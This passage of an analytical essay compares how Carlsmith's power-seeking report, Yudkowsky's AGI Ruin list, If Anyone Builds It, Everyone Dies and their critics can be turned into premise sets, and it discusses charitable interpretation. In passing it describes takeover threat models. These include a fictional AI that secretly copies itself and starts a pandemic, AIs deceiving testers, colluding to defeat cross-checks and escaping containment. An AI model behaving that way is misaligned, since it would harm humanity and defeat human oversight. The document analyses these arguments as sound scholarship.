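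Readers can easily overlook the conditions in the "assumes" column. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5, that AI will disempower humanity, applies only if misaligned systems have already done something like a trillion dollars of damage. His probability that premises 1 to 5 are all true is 5.4%. Thorstad openly drops the conditions when he restates the list, so premise 4 becomes "Some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways". This does no harm to his paper, which is about whether the premises are true and does not multiply probabilities. But putting Carlsmith's 65% next to Thorstad's sentence would badly overstate Carlsmith's view, since his probability that premises 1 to 4 all hold is only 13.5%.

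### What the numbered sentences leave to the definitions

Carlsmith wrote the premises himself, but they still need reconstruction because several ordinary words in them have special meanings. A restatement that uses the ordinary meanings will attribute different claims to him.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in premise 2. In his example, people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood. He would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. So premise 2 could be true even if no customer wanted an AI that made strategic plans, as long as building one was the cheapest way to get something they did want. A critic who argued only that nobody needs such an AI would not have refuted the premise.

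People shorten premise 3 more often than the others, usually to something like "alignment is hard". In Carlsmith's sense, a system is misaligned if it does something its designers did not intend because of a problem with its objectives. A trading program designed to make money for its owner that has that objective but misjudges a share price has failed, but it is not misaligned. The premise is about practical alignment in one respect, which a system has if it would not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it would actually meet once deployed.

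Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would pass on every physically possible input. He is much less sure about practical alignment, because people can restrict a system's abilities and watch what it does. The premise also compares two difficulties, so it would be false if safe systems were extremely hard to build but unsafe ones that anyone would want to deploy were just as hard. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many unsafe systems in advance, unless they deceive their testers. His 40% covers all of this, so it would be a mistake to report it as his credence that alignment is hard.

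Premise 4 has a threshold of a trillion dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith puts at about $160 billion in 2021 dollars. An AI that stole a few thousand dollars would be seeking power in an unintended way but would fall far short of the threshold. Carlsmith gives premise 5 only 40%, mainly because the disempowerment of humanity is so far above this threshold.

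The last premise doesn't mention death. Permanent loss of control could drastically reduce the value of humanity's future even if billions of people were still alive. Carlsmith leaves 5% for the possibility that such a loss would not be so bad, for example because the AI systems in charge went on to create something valuable. Danaher's version of Bostrom's argument lacks this premise.

Even the author's wording varies slightly. In the introduction, premise 2 is about incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, while the section with the probabilities mentions only building them. The abstract uses "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems" instead of APS systems, and "aligned" without defining it. The author assigns the probabilities to the later, more technical wording, so a premise set that includes them should use that wording.

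### The higher estimate and the shorter version

In his May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new credences for the six premises, so readers cannot see directly where he changed his mind. If he had become certain of premise 1 and changed nothing else, the product would have risen only to 7.9%, and adding the percentage point or two he allowed for other scenarios would still leave the total just short of 10%. Faster AI progress therefore cannot explain the whole change unless it also affected his other credences. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to about 78% would bring the product to 10%, as would smaller increases in several premises at once.

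On 22 March 2023, Carlsmith announced a version of his report less than half as long as the original (*Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, 2023). Oxford University Press published the shorter version as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Thorstad, one of the book's three editors, says that the six premises in his 2026 paper come directly from that chapter. The only changes he declares are dropping the conditions and labeling each premise. He describes the 2021 list as "slightly expanded".

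On this evidence the list did not change. Thorstad's copy has the same six premises in the same order, the same deadline of 2070, and almost the same wording as the 2021 abstract. It lacks the trillion-dollar threshold and the three defining properties of APS systems. Carlsmith had not changed his mind about these details, but a reader who compared the full 2021 list with Thorstad's might think he had withdrawn the threshold. Thorstad's copy also has "relatively powerful" in premise 3 where the report has "relevantly powerful". This looks like a slip, and it replaces a word that pointed to a definition with a vague comparison.

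### Possibilities and percentages

Before the report came out, Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, for rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible" and "significant risk". Carlsmith nevertheless went back to such words when he summed up the shorter version. In the conclusion he quoted in his announcement, it is "quite plausible" that building AI agents that don't seek power over humans will be difficult, "plausible" that people will deploy the unsafe ones anyway, and "plausible" that efforts to contain them will fail. In 2021 he had given the closest premises 40%, 65% and 40%. His estimates had risen by 2023, so these figures no longer apply exactly, but readers couldn't have worked out even their order from the words.

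Stated credences make it much easier to find where people disagree. Rohin Shah, who wrote the research digest Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had set premise 4 too low and moved to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies. Bostrom's "could easily" gives no number, so a reader who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 60% may both think they agree with him.

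Probabilities can also make an argument look more fully stated than it is. Carlsmith had two general doubts about his argument. It felt to him like a very specific way for things to go, and most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts "hazily" in the probabilities. Each credence therefore includes a reduction that no premise mentions, and a critic could answer every point in the report without addressing it. Soares objects instead that multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages tends to make the result too low.

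Readers sometimes combine the two styles and get something that neither author wrote. *Summary* (rileyharris 2023), a summary of the shorter version, regroups the six premises into three points: AI agents could become feasible, with perhaps strong incentives to build them; it might be much harder to build aligned ones; and deployed misaligned systems might seek power, perhaps to the point of completely disempowering humanity. It then reports that Carlsmith thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that these "three events" all occur by 2070. But if the hedges are part of the points, the percentage is attached to the wrong claims. For example, it may well be 90% probable that alignment might be hard, but Carlsmith's figure is the probability that all three events actually happen, so the analyst has to delete every "might" before recording the percentage.

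The two genres also differ in what an analyst can learn from finding or not finding a claim. Bostrom discussed the case for starting research early, which is weak evidence that he believed it. Carlsmith includes only the premises his conclusion needs, so leaving a claim out doesn't show that he rejects it. He says that he is less focused than some writers on very rapid gains in AI capability and on one actor coming to dominate the world. None of his premises requires a single machine to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and premise 5 allows for many systems disempowering humanity together. But he does discuss very rapid progress as a way that attempts to contain AI could fail, and calls its plausibility "a very open question". A premise set that recorded only his six sentences would make him look as if he had rejected Bostrom's first premise, when his argument just doesn't depend on it.

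## The numbered list and the popular book

Carlsmith's argument needs all six of its numbered premises. Yudkowsky's list of lethalities has 43 numbered items, but a critic could refute a dozen of them without refuting the conclusion. His numbers only let readers say which point they mean. He numbered three points in the preamble −3, −2 and −1 so that they would not clash with the rest.

Most items in *AGI Ruin* are replies to people who expect humanity to survive, so an analyst has to work out which belief each reply is meant to correct. A sample shows how varied the items are.

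| Item | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will not stop at human ability. The program AlphaZero passed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing itself. | Claim about AI |
| 2 | A capable enough AI with internet access could get people to make nanotechnology for it, and then kill everyone. | Claim about AI |
| 16 | Training an AI on an exact target does not make it pursue that target in new situations. | Claim about AI |
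| 5 | Building only weak, safe AI is no solution, because somebody else will build a stronger one. | Rebuttal |
| 26 | Discovering that a weak AI plans to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a strong one that doesn't. | Rebuttal |
| 35 | Making AIs check each other's work fails once they can strike deals with each other. | Rebuttal |
| 38 | The field of AI safety is not making real progress and could not recognise it. | Judgment about the field |
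| 40 | Paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each would not produce great alignment work. | Judgment about the field |
| 42 | Nobody has a plan for survival. | Judgment about the field |

Turning a rebuttal into a premise is awkward. If nobody was going to rely on AIs to check each other, item 35 could be false and humanity would be no safer. The conclusion depends on a more general claim, that none of the available proposals works. Refuting proposals one at a time supports this claim but can't establish it, because somebody may think of another. Yudkowsky makes the general claim in item 42, writing that every candidate plan has gaping holes he can point to instantly.

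The items also overlap. Items 21 and 22 give different reasons for the same claim, that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. In items 7, 11 and 30, Yudkowsky denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts". A pivotal act is something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI. A pivotal weak act would be one that an AI could carry out without being capable enough to be dangerous. An analyst who gave every item its own premise would count the first claim twice and the second three times.

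Emphasis also doesn't reliably show which items matter most. In item 3 Yudkowsky traces practically all of the lethality to the need to succeed on the first critical try, because a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everyone. In item 10 he traces a huge amount of it to the gap between safe training conditions and dangerous use. Yet in a comment on one of his published dialogues, he asked readers not to summarise him as having a main idea or a key point, since everybody finds different things obvious. He wrote that orthogonality and instrumental convergence used to be common sticking points, but that most of the people he was now addressing had others. The space he gives a claim is therefore better evidence of whether his readers disputed it than of how much his argument depends on it.

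The preamble matters more than most of the items because it contains the two theses Yudkowsky takes as known and sets how strong the conclusion is. By his standard, people have solved alignment if anyone at all survives. A heading in *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* uses a stricter standard, under which an AI is aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe. A permanent AI takeover that left a few million people alive would meet Yudkowsky's standard but would still be an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky had warned that anyone who attributed a stricter standard to him had misread him.

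Point −1 also limits the conclusion. Yudkowsky claims only that people are not on course to solve alignment in time, on the first critical try, not that it is impossible. He thinks they could manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and probably within six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He also calls the list poorly organised, so an analyst can rearrange it without being unfaithful to him.

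### Two answers to Chalmers

Neither of the versions that followed Chalmers's request is strictly a reconstruction of the list. Bensinger wrote his own argument and cited the list as one source among many. His *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is about "STEM-level" AGI, which has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people do. "Early" systems are those that somebody builds within five years of the technology's invention. Shortened and partly reworded, the argument is:

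1. As a strong default, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation will want to kill all humans if it can, unless it values human survival as an end.
2. As a strong default, STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival as an end.
3. As a strong default, early STEM-level AGIs will be able to understand their situation and to kill all humans if they want.
4. If it is very likely that no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination will come first, then given 1 to 3 it is very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.
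5. It is very likely that no such breakthrough will come first.
6. So it is very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.

The defaults in lines 1 and 2 apply only if there are no alignment breakthroughs, and the default in line 3 also assumes no breakthroughs in global coordination.

In the main text, Bensinger cites 32 of Yudkowsky's 43 items by number. He assigns 26 of them, including most of the list's technical content, to a single subclaim under premise 2, that developers will struggle to give an early AGI even goals that are good enough for safety. One of the 26 is the first critical try, to which Yudkowsky traced practically all of the lethality. The five premises themselves do not mention it.

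Bensinger also adds arguments for instrumental convergence, which the list takes for granted, and divides them according to how careful the developers are. One pair of subclaims implies that developers who make no effort will build dangerous systems. Another, which he calls much stronger, is that even the most safety-conscious developers will by default fail to remove the danger from a system powerful enough for a pivotal act. He also treats global coordination as a possible way to prevent ruin. Yudkowsky allows for this only grudgingly, writing in item 4 of *AGI Ruin* that restraint by all the powerful actors would merely delay the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

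Bensinger shaped some of the premises for Chalmers, the philosopher who asked for them. He says the more important claim for him is that AGI systems very likely won't value a wonderful future of any kind, with or without biological humans. He wrote about human survival because he guessed that Chalmers wanted an argument that a wide range of readers would immediately see as important. He also discusses the goals of AI systems mainly for Chalmers's readers, and points out that his earlier list of basic reasons doesn't discuss goals at all. Someone comparing the two texts, written a short time apart, could wrongly conclude that he had added a premise about goals.

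Erhardt built his sixteen lines from four short arguments:

- **Lines 1 to 3.** A powerful AI with a utility function will move the world towards what that function ranks highly. Failing at alignment means giving a powerful AI a utility function hostile to human values, so the world will move against those values.
- **Lines 4 to 9.** Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values. People will use gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors, and this is an unreliable way to give an AI a utility function. So they will most likely give it a hostile one.
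- **Lines 10 to 13.** Resources are limited, and pursuing one utility function takes resources away from others. So most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, as line 4 states.
- **Lines 14 to 16.** Natural selection was an unreliable way to give humans the goal of spreading their genes, since it gave them various substitutes. Gradient descent is similar, so it is unreliable too, as line 8 states.

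Six of the lines are conclusions, and lines 4 and 8 repeat two of these as premises, so the argument rests on eight claims. The weakest is probably line 5, that if most possible utility functions are hostile, an unreliable process will most likely pick a hostile one. That would follow if "unreliable" meant that the process picked at random from everything possible. But an unreliable baker who seldom makes the loaf he intended still nearly always makes bread. Gradient descent might likewise miss the intended goal and still land near it. Yudkowsky offers more on this point in items 21 and 22, where he tries to explain why an AI's goals would go badly wrong once its abilities had grown.

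Erhardt puts the evolutionary comparison on its own line as an explicit analogy, which makes it easier to attack than in Yudkowsky's item 16, where it is mixed in with other reasons. He reduces everything in Yudkowsky's list about how an AI could defeat humanity to the word "powerful" in line 1, and he omits the first critical try, deception, confinement and the state of the research field. His conclusions are about hostile utility functions and a world that moves against human values, so they could be true even if nobody died.

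Bensinger had recommended starting with another version, by Yudkowsky himself, which consists of four numbered statements. The first three are orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility that AIs will gain ability very rapidly or end up far more capable than people. The fourth is that together they make unfriendly AI a critical problem to solve. The economist Bryan Caplan answered the statements one by one in *So Far*. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but objected that no creature or group is. He thought Yudkowsky's conclusion required the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice.

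The four statements and the list are nearly complementary. Yudkowsky states orthogonality and instrumental convergence in the four statements and assumes them in the list. The four statements conclude that the problem is critical, though it may have a solution, while the list is about failing to find one. An analyst who treated the four statements as a summary of the list would therefore understate the list's conclusion.

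### Parable, analogy and a website

*If Anyone Builds It* has a plainer conclusion than the list, but its supporting material is harder to sort. Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) summarises the plot. Sable secretly copies itself, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that this scenario is not a prediction. Where they could, they included alternative turns to illustrate that the story ends badly whichever way it goes. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the route, because many paths lead to the same end.

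Sable's actions therefore don't belong in the premise set, but the claim about many paths does. Kraus finds it implausible that the company in the story does no real safety testing and that the world has no meaningful AI regulation. That is a fair criticism of the story, but it counts against the argument only if the other paths to extinction also require such carelessness.

Taking a premise from the story can also make the argument bolder. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) notes that the AI in the story is at first only about as capable as a moderately gifted human genius. It then describes Yudkowsky and Soares as confident that even an AI of that level would destroy humanity, but their stated thesis is only about superintelligence.

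For analogies, the question is whether the authors offer them as evidence or only as illustrations. In one analogy, humans evolved to like energy-rich food, which helped their ancestors survive, and now they make ice cream and calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, an AI that behaves helpfully in training may want something different once it has more options. If this is evidence, the argument needs the premise that AI training resembles natural selection in the relevant way. Kraus denies that it does, because no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. If the analogy only illustrates a point that the authors support in some other way, his objection does not undermine that point.

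Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, takes the second view. Replying to a blogger who complained that the book offered metaphors and parables instead of arguments, he said that its arguments are simple and that many of its words are there to build intuition for uninformed readers. He granted that the main text does not fully explore how evolution differs from AI training. The book's website has an argument that doesn't rely on evolution. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might do so because it likes bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Each of these preferences would produce the same behaviour in training but could lead to different behaviour later. An analyst who uses this argument should keep it separate from the evolution analogy, so that criticism of one isn't taken to refute both.

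One analogy can also support two premises. Yudkowsky and Soares use Stockfish, a chess program, to explain what they mean by an AI's wants. Stockfish "wants" to win, they say, in the sense that it defends its pieces and exploits openings. They also use it to show that one can know who will win without knowing the moves. Someone who rejects this second use, which compares chess to war, can still accept the first.

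Anyone reconstructing the book's argument has to decide whether to include its website. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote the book to stand on its own and cover the entire core argument, and that the online material is for particular questions and objections. Critics have used the online material anyway. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, found it exasperating to have to reconstruct half the argument and then check the online notes for an important missing step. Kraus takes several of Yudkowsky and Soares's replies from the website, including that an AI people can safely test operates under a different regime from one that could kill them.

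The authors' own statement is a good reason to count only the book's text as the stated argument. Any step that appears only online is then an implicit premise of the book, and the online version is good evidence of how they would word it. If the website were included, the same step would count as stated, and the 2025 argument would look more complete than it is in the book that most readers bought.

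### Three critics' versions

Piper lists three explicit premises: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed. She adds two implicit premises, which she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for: that there is no near-term way to build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs before acting.

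Kraus instead sets out three questions that he thinks the authors leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. An analyst has to turn each question into a claim before adding it to a premise set, and could choose a weak or a strong answer. For alignment, Kraus quotes the authors' own answer, that the challenge is not surmountable with anything like humanity's current knowledge and skill.

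Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, approached the book as safety engineers. They wanted a way to check whether people who make decisions about AI understand them well enough, and used the book as a hard test case. They start from the claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence using current techniques, it causes civilisational catastrophe. They divide it into four subclaims, all of which have to be true:

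- **Reachable.** Current techniques can produce a superintelligence.
- **Unaligned.** Nobody can specify or inspect the goals of such a system, it will seek power, and indifference to humans is enough to make it lethal.
- **Overpowers.** It gains a decisive advantage and escapes containment.
- **Irreversible.** Nobody can try again after the first lethal failure, and the system hides its misalignment until people have lost control.

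Yudkowsky and Soares also want a treaty that bans the development of superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues point out that a decision to sign it requires two more claims, for which they find far less argument: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now.

| Claim | Piper | Kraus | Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current techniques can produce superintelligence | Not listed | Not among his questions | Reachable |
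| It will have long-term goals | Implicit premise | Not among his questions | Assumed in Unaligned |
| Its goals will be deadly to humans | Explicit premise | First question | Unaligned |
| It could defeat humanity | Explicit premise | Second question | Overpowers |
| People cannot learn from a first failure | Not listed | Discussed under the third question | Irreversible |
| Existing plans will fail | Explicit premise | First and third questions | Spread over three subclaims |
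| Action cannot wait | Implicit premise | Bears on the third question | Needed for the treaty |
| A treaty is the best remedy | Not listed | Not among his questions | Needed for the treaty |

All three include the claims that the AI's goals would be deadly and that it would win, so these two are the safest to attribute to the book. They disagree on whether the claims are true. Piper thinks a superintelligence with long-term goals would defeat human plans as easily as a parent defeats a five-year-old's, but she finished the book still unsure whether people could shape its goals. Kraus has doubts about both claims.

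Only Piper treats the claim that a superintelligence would have long-term goals as a separate premise. She says many optimists imagine a much better ChatGPT that answers questions and wants nothing else. Her remark that the authors barely argue for this premise is too harsh. Kraus quotes them as saying that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want", and they use the chess program to explain why. Still, this supports a weaker claim than the one Piper attributes to them, because training for success might usually produce long-term goals even if some other method could avoid them.

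Only Kraus treats what happens in the meantime as a separate question. Job losses, scams or attacks might alarm the public and bring regulation, and researchers might use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. But the thesis is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. If regulation prevents anyone from building it, or research produces very different techniques, the thesis doesn't apply, but that doesn't make it false. These possibilities count mainly against the claim that only a ban can save humanity.

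For the same reason, the title claim does not need Barrett and colleagues' first subclaim. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" could be true even if nobody can build it with current techniques, just as "if you drink that, you'll be ill" could be true of a bottle nobody can open. The claim that superintelligence can be built belongs with the case for the treaty, since there would be little point in banning something impossible. Harms separates the claims this way, finding two theses in the book besides the title's: that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better methods.

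Barrett and colleagues also change the wording in ways that matter later. "Current techniques" is narrower than "anything remotely like current techniques", so a company with a modest improvement would fall outside their claim but not the book's. "Civilisational catastrophe" is weaker than everyone's death. They treat some claims as "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are true enough to be useful. One is that people should model AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, as seeking power. Someone can accept that as a precaution without believing that every such AI seeks power.

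None of the three lists includes a sudden jump in AI ability, but Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thinks the argument depends on one. She says the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence holds only if existing AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn from them. She counts two sentences about such a jump in the book's introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Elsewhere in her review, Piper calls the idea that a lab might stumble into superintelligence overnight the weakest part of the argument, although she too leaves the jump off her list.

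### Everyone dies, or everyone very probably dies

Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die, without a "probably". *Book Review*, which is favourable, would add the word. AI Frontiers introduces the book with an even weaker claim, that the default outcome is a loss of control with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. Elsewhere in the same summary, it states the title claim without softening it.

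Harms thinks many critics misidentify the book's conclusion. On his reading, the thesis is that if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. He says that the authors' pessimism comes from years of failing to find solutions, and that a non-expert who became equally pessimistic after reading one short book would be making a mistake.

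The difference can change the numbers a great deal. The blogger Harms was answering gave five ways in which people might escape catastrophe, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

| Way out | Probability | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
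| People shut the AI down after near misses | 60% | 40% |
| The AI cannot kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%, the blogger's probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. But a future in which nobody builds superintelligence is no evidence against the title claim. The same is arguably true of a future in which researchers first invent very different methods, or in which people shut AI down before it becomes superintelligent. Without those three rows, the product is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. This figure is rough, because the blogger estimated the 80% assuming everything else had already failed. Even so, by the blogger's own estimates, the book's thesis is about nine times as probable as a reader would infer from the review's 2.6%.

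Harms is right about the sentence, and a premise set should state the event itself as the conclusion. His defence doesn't answer every critic, however. Kraus calls Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence premature, but he also argues that they have not settled how hard alignment is or whether an AI would win. Those objections are to the premises, and they would be just as strong if Yudkowsky and Soares had never mentioned their confidence. The case for the treaty also requires much less than certainty. Kraus himself says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, so someone could reject the title claim and still sign the treaty.

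### One premise set for each text

The reconstruction of the list of lethalities uses only the June 2022 post, including its preamble but not the comments. The item numbers show where each line comes from.

1. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are true. (Point −3.)
2. AI will not stop at human ability, and a capable enough system could defeat humanity with very little to start from. (Items 1 and 2.)
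3. So a dangerously capable system that was not aligned would kill everyone, and nobody would get a second try. (From 1 and 2; item 3.)
4. Several groups will become able to build dangerously capable systems, and one of them will do so unless somebody uses an aligned system to stop them. (Items 4 to 9.)
5. With the methods people have, alignment achieved at safe levels of ability will not carry over to dangerous ones. (Items 10 to 24.)
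6. Inspecting such systems, confining them or setting them against each other will not make up for this. (Items 25 to 36.)
7. Nobody is on course to find a method that works in time. (Point −1 and items 37 to 43.)
8. So, on the present course, somebody will run a dangerously capable system that is not aligned. (From 4 to 7.)
9. So, on the present course, everyone will die. (From 3 and 8.)

Line 3 is stronger than lines 1 and 2 strictly support, because an AI might have reasons to kill everyone without acting on them, as Thorstad's bank robbery example illustrates. The set includes line 3 because Yudkowsky asserts it outright in item 3. Line 7 is about the research field in 2022, so it could become false without Yudkowsky having been wrong.

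The reconstruction of *If Anyone Builds It* uses only the printed book. "It" means an artificial superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. The reconstruction adds the line in square brackets.

1. The builders would grow it by training, without being able to choose or check what it ended up wanting.
2. A mind that people train to succeed comes to want things, in the sense that it steers towards particular outcomes.
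3. People would get only one try, so they could not learn from a failure how to correct its wants.
4. So it would want things that nobody had chosen. (From 1 to 3.)
5. Keeping people alive would not be part of the best way to get those things.
6. It would be able to kill everyone, whatever people did to contain or fight it.
7. [It would do whatever best got it what it wanted, even if that killed everyone.]
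8. So if anyone builds it, everyone will die. (From 4 to 7.)

The list has no separate line for Piper's doomed plans, because plans for alignment fail under lines 1 and 3 and plans for containment fail under line 6. It omits fast takeoff because Yudkowsky denies relying on it, and Collier's objection applies to line 3. The case for the treaty is a separate argument that starts from line 8 and adds three premises: somebody may well build superintelligence with something like current techniques, a treaty is the best way to prevent this, and the treaty can't wait. The authors give a reason for the third premise in their draft treaty, which Barrett and colleagues quote. They say nobody knows how much further progress would produce a superintelligence, so the parties must not permit work that brings it materially closer.

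## Reading charitably without rewriting the author

The premise set for Yudkowsky's list of lethalities has a gap. He asserts that a dangerously capable, unaligned AI would kill everyone, but an AI could have reasons to do that and not act on them. A charitable analyst could look for a weaker sense of "would" that his wording allows, such as "would unless something unusual happened". The analyst could instead add a premise Yudkowsky never wrote, perhaps that such an AI always acts on its strongest reasons. Or the analyst could set the post aside and make the best available case for expecting extinction, regardless of who first thought of it.

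People use "charity" for three different policies: choosing the best reading the text allows, repairing the argument with material from outside the text, and building the strongest case for the conclusion. An implicit premise still belongs in the reading if the author was clearly committed to it, because a faithful reading covers the author's commitments as well as their words. A repaired argument or a new case may be better than the original, but it is partly or wholly the analyst's own. "Steelmanning", the popular word for answering an opposing view at its strongest, can mean either repairing the argument or building a new case.

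### Reasons for charity and their limits

Michael Scriven's textbook *Reasoning* (1976) is the usual starting point. Scriven told critics to make the best interpretation of their material rather than the worst. He argued that this was fair to the author and also prudent, because an author whose argument fails on a technicality can reword it slightly and escape the objection.

Ralph Johnson, in *Charity Begins at Home* (1981), accepted both reasons but thought Scriven took the advice too far. His example was William French Smith, Ronald Reagan's nominee for attorney general, who belonged to two clubs that discriminated against women and black people. Smith told senators that belonging to an all-male club was no more evidence of discrimination than belonging to the Boy Scouts or the Davis Cup tennis team. A critic could make him sound more sensible by deleting the silly comparisons, but little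 of his argument would be left. When the critic has to supply most of the argument, Johnson wrote, "This is not charity; it is welfare!" He thought Smith should answer for the reasoning Smith gave.

Later that year, the philosopher Trudy Govier pointed out in *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity* that "the best interpretation" is ambiguous. It can mean a careful reading that catches irony and qualifications, which nobody opposes. It can mean the best argument that anyone could extract from the passage, which she rejected because it mixes up constructing an argument with appraising someone else's. Or it can mean the most plausible of several readings that the text supports equally well. She was willing to defend this last version, which she later called moderate charity. It is a tie-breaker, so it doesn't apply when the evidence already favours one reading.

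Govier (1987), in *A New Approach to Charity*, applied charitable reading to a newspaper column about the Soviet boycott of the 1984 Olympics. The columnist called it certain that existing nuclear weapons would not disappear and that hostility between the superpowers would not abate. Adding "in the foreseeable future" would make both claims easier to believe, but he had called them certain, so Govier left them as they were and judged the argument flawed. By the same standard, an analyst should not add "probably" to the title claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

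Jonathan Adler argued in *Why Be Charitable?* that people who analyse arguments to find out what is true should test the strongest version, because a line of reasoning that fails at its strongest has failed a more severe test. Govier replied in *On Adler On Charity* that this assumes the critic already has an argument with weaker and stronger versions, when the critic actually has a passage that may express several different arguments. If the critic strengthens the premises, the test shows how well those new premises support the conclusion, not how well the author's do. She did allow that a critic interested only in whether the conclusion is true may replace the author's reasons with better ones. A government deciding what to do about AI can sensibly do this, since it has no particular need to know who thought of an argument.

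It is also unclear what makes a reading the strongest. Marcin Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* (2012) considers the argument "Don't trust him, he's a liar". The premise is easy to defend if a liar is anyone who has told a lie, but it then gives almost no reason for distrust. If "liar" means someone who lies habitually, the premise gives a good reason but needs far more evidence. The most charitable reading of the premise therefore differs from the most charitable reading of the whole argument.

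The orthogonality thesis has the same problem, since it is easy to defend only as a claim about what is possible. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as a stronger claim, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. An analyst who picks the reading of each premise that is easiest to defend may leave the author with true premises that don't support the conclusion.

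In *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, Katharina Stevens (2021) argues that people who argue with each other have a moral duty of charity, though other considerations can outweigh it. Drawing someone into an argument without making a real effort to understand their reasons is humiliating, she says, because it treats them as less than an equal. She asks the interpreter to assume that the other person has reasons that are good from their own point of view. Looking instead for reasons that the interpreter finds convincing becomes what she calls toxic charity when those reasons replace the other person's.

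Stevens explicitly limits the duty to live exchanges and excludes cases like working out what David Hume argued about induction, so it does not strictly cover comparing a book from 2014 with one from 2025. Her standard is still useful for that comparison. Bostrom's premises should make sense given what he believed in 2014, whether or not they would persuade a reader who knows what happened afterwards.

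### Does "intelligence" mean one thing or two?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon set out to reconstruct the standard argument for AI risk charitably. They drew on Good, Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others to produce a version with just two premises, and concluded that the argument fails.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control. (The singularity claim.)
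2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (The orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, as in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal one already has. Bostrom says in his 2012 paper that he uses the word in roughly this sense.

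Müller and Cannon anticipate the reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a superintelligence has both, but they say that this doesn't help. Suppose that every airline pilot has excellent eyesight. People with excellent eyesight can be terrified of flying, but it doesn't follow that an airline pilot can be, because the job requires more than eyesight and one of its other requirements may rule out that terror. Similarly, general intelligence might include some further ability, such as ethical reflection, that rules out murderous goals.

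Müller and Cannon then tried using a single meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so one would expect a greater intellect to be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human without threatening anyone. A chess program knows nothing about the world beyond the board, and Müller and Cannon ask how it would ever step outside the game.

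Müller and Cannon found the usual picture of a dangerous AI arbitrary. People who worry about a superintelligent Go player expect it to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, and that it cannot win if it is switched off. Müller and Cannon saw no reason why it would realise these things but not that killing everyone would be bad. They concluded that the standard argument is unsound, but accepted that badly designed or badly used AI could still do very significant damage.

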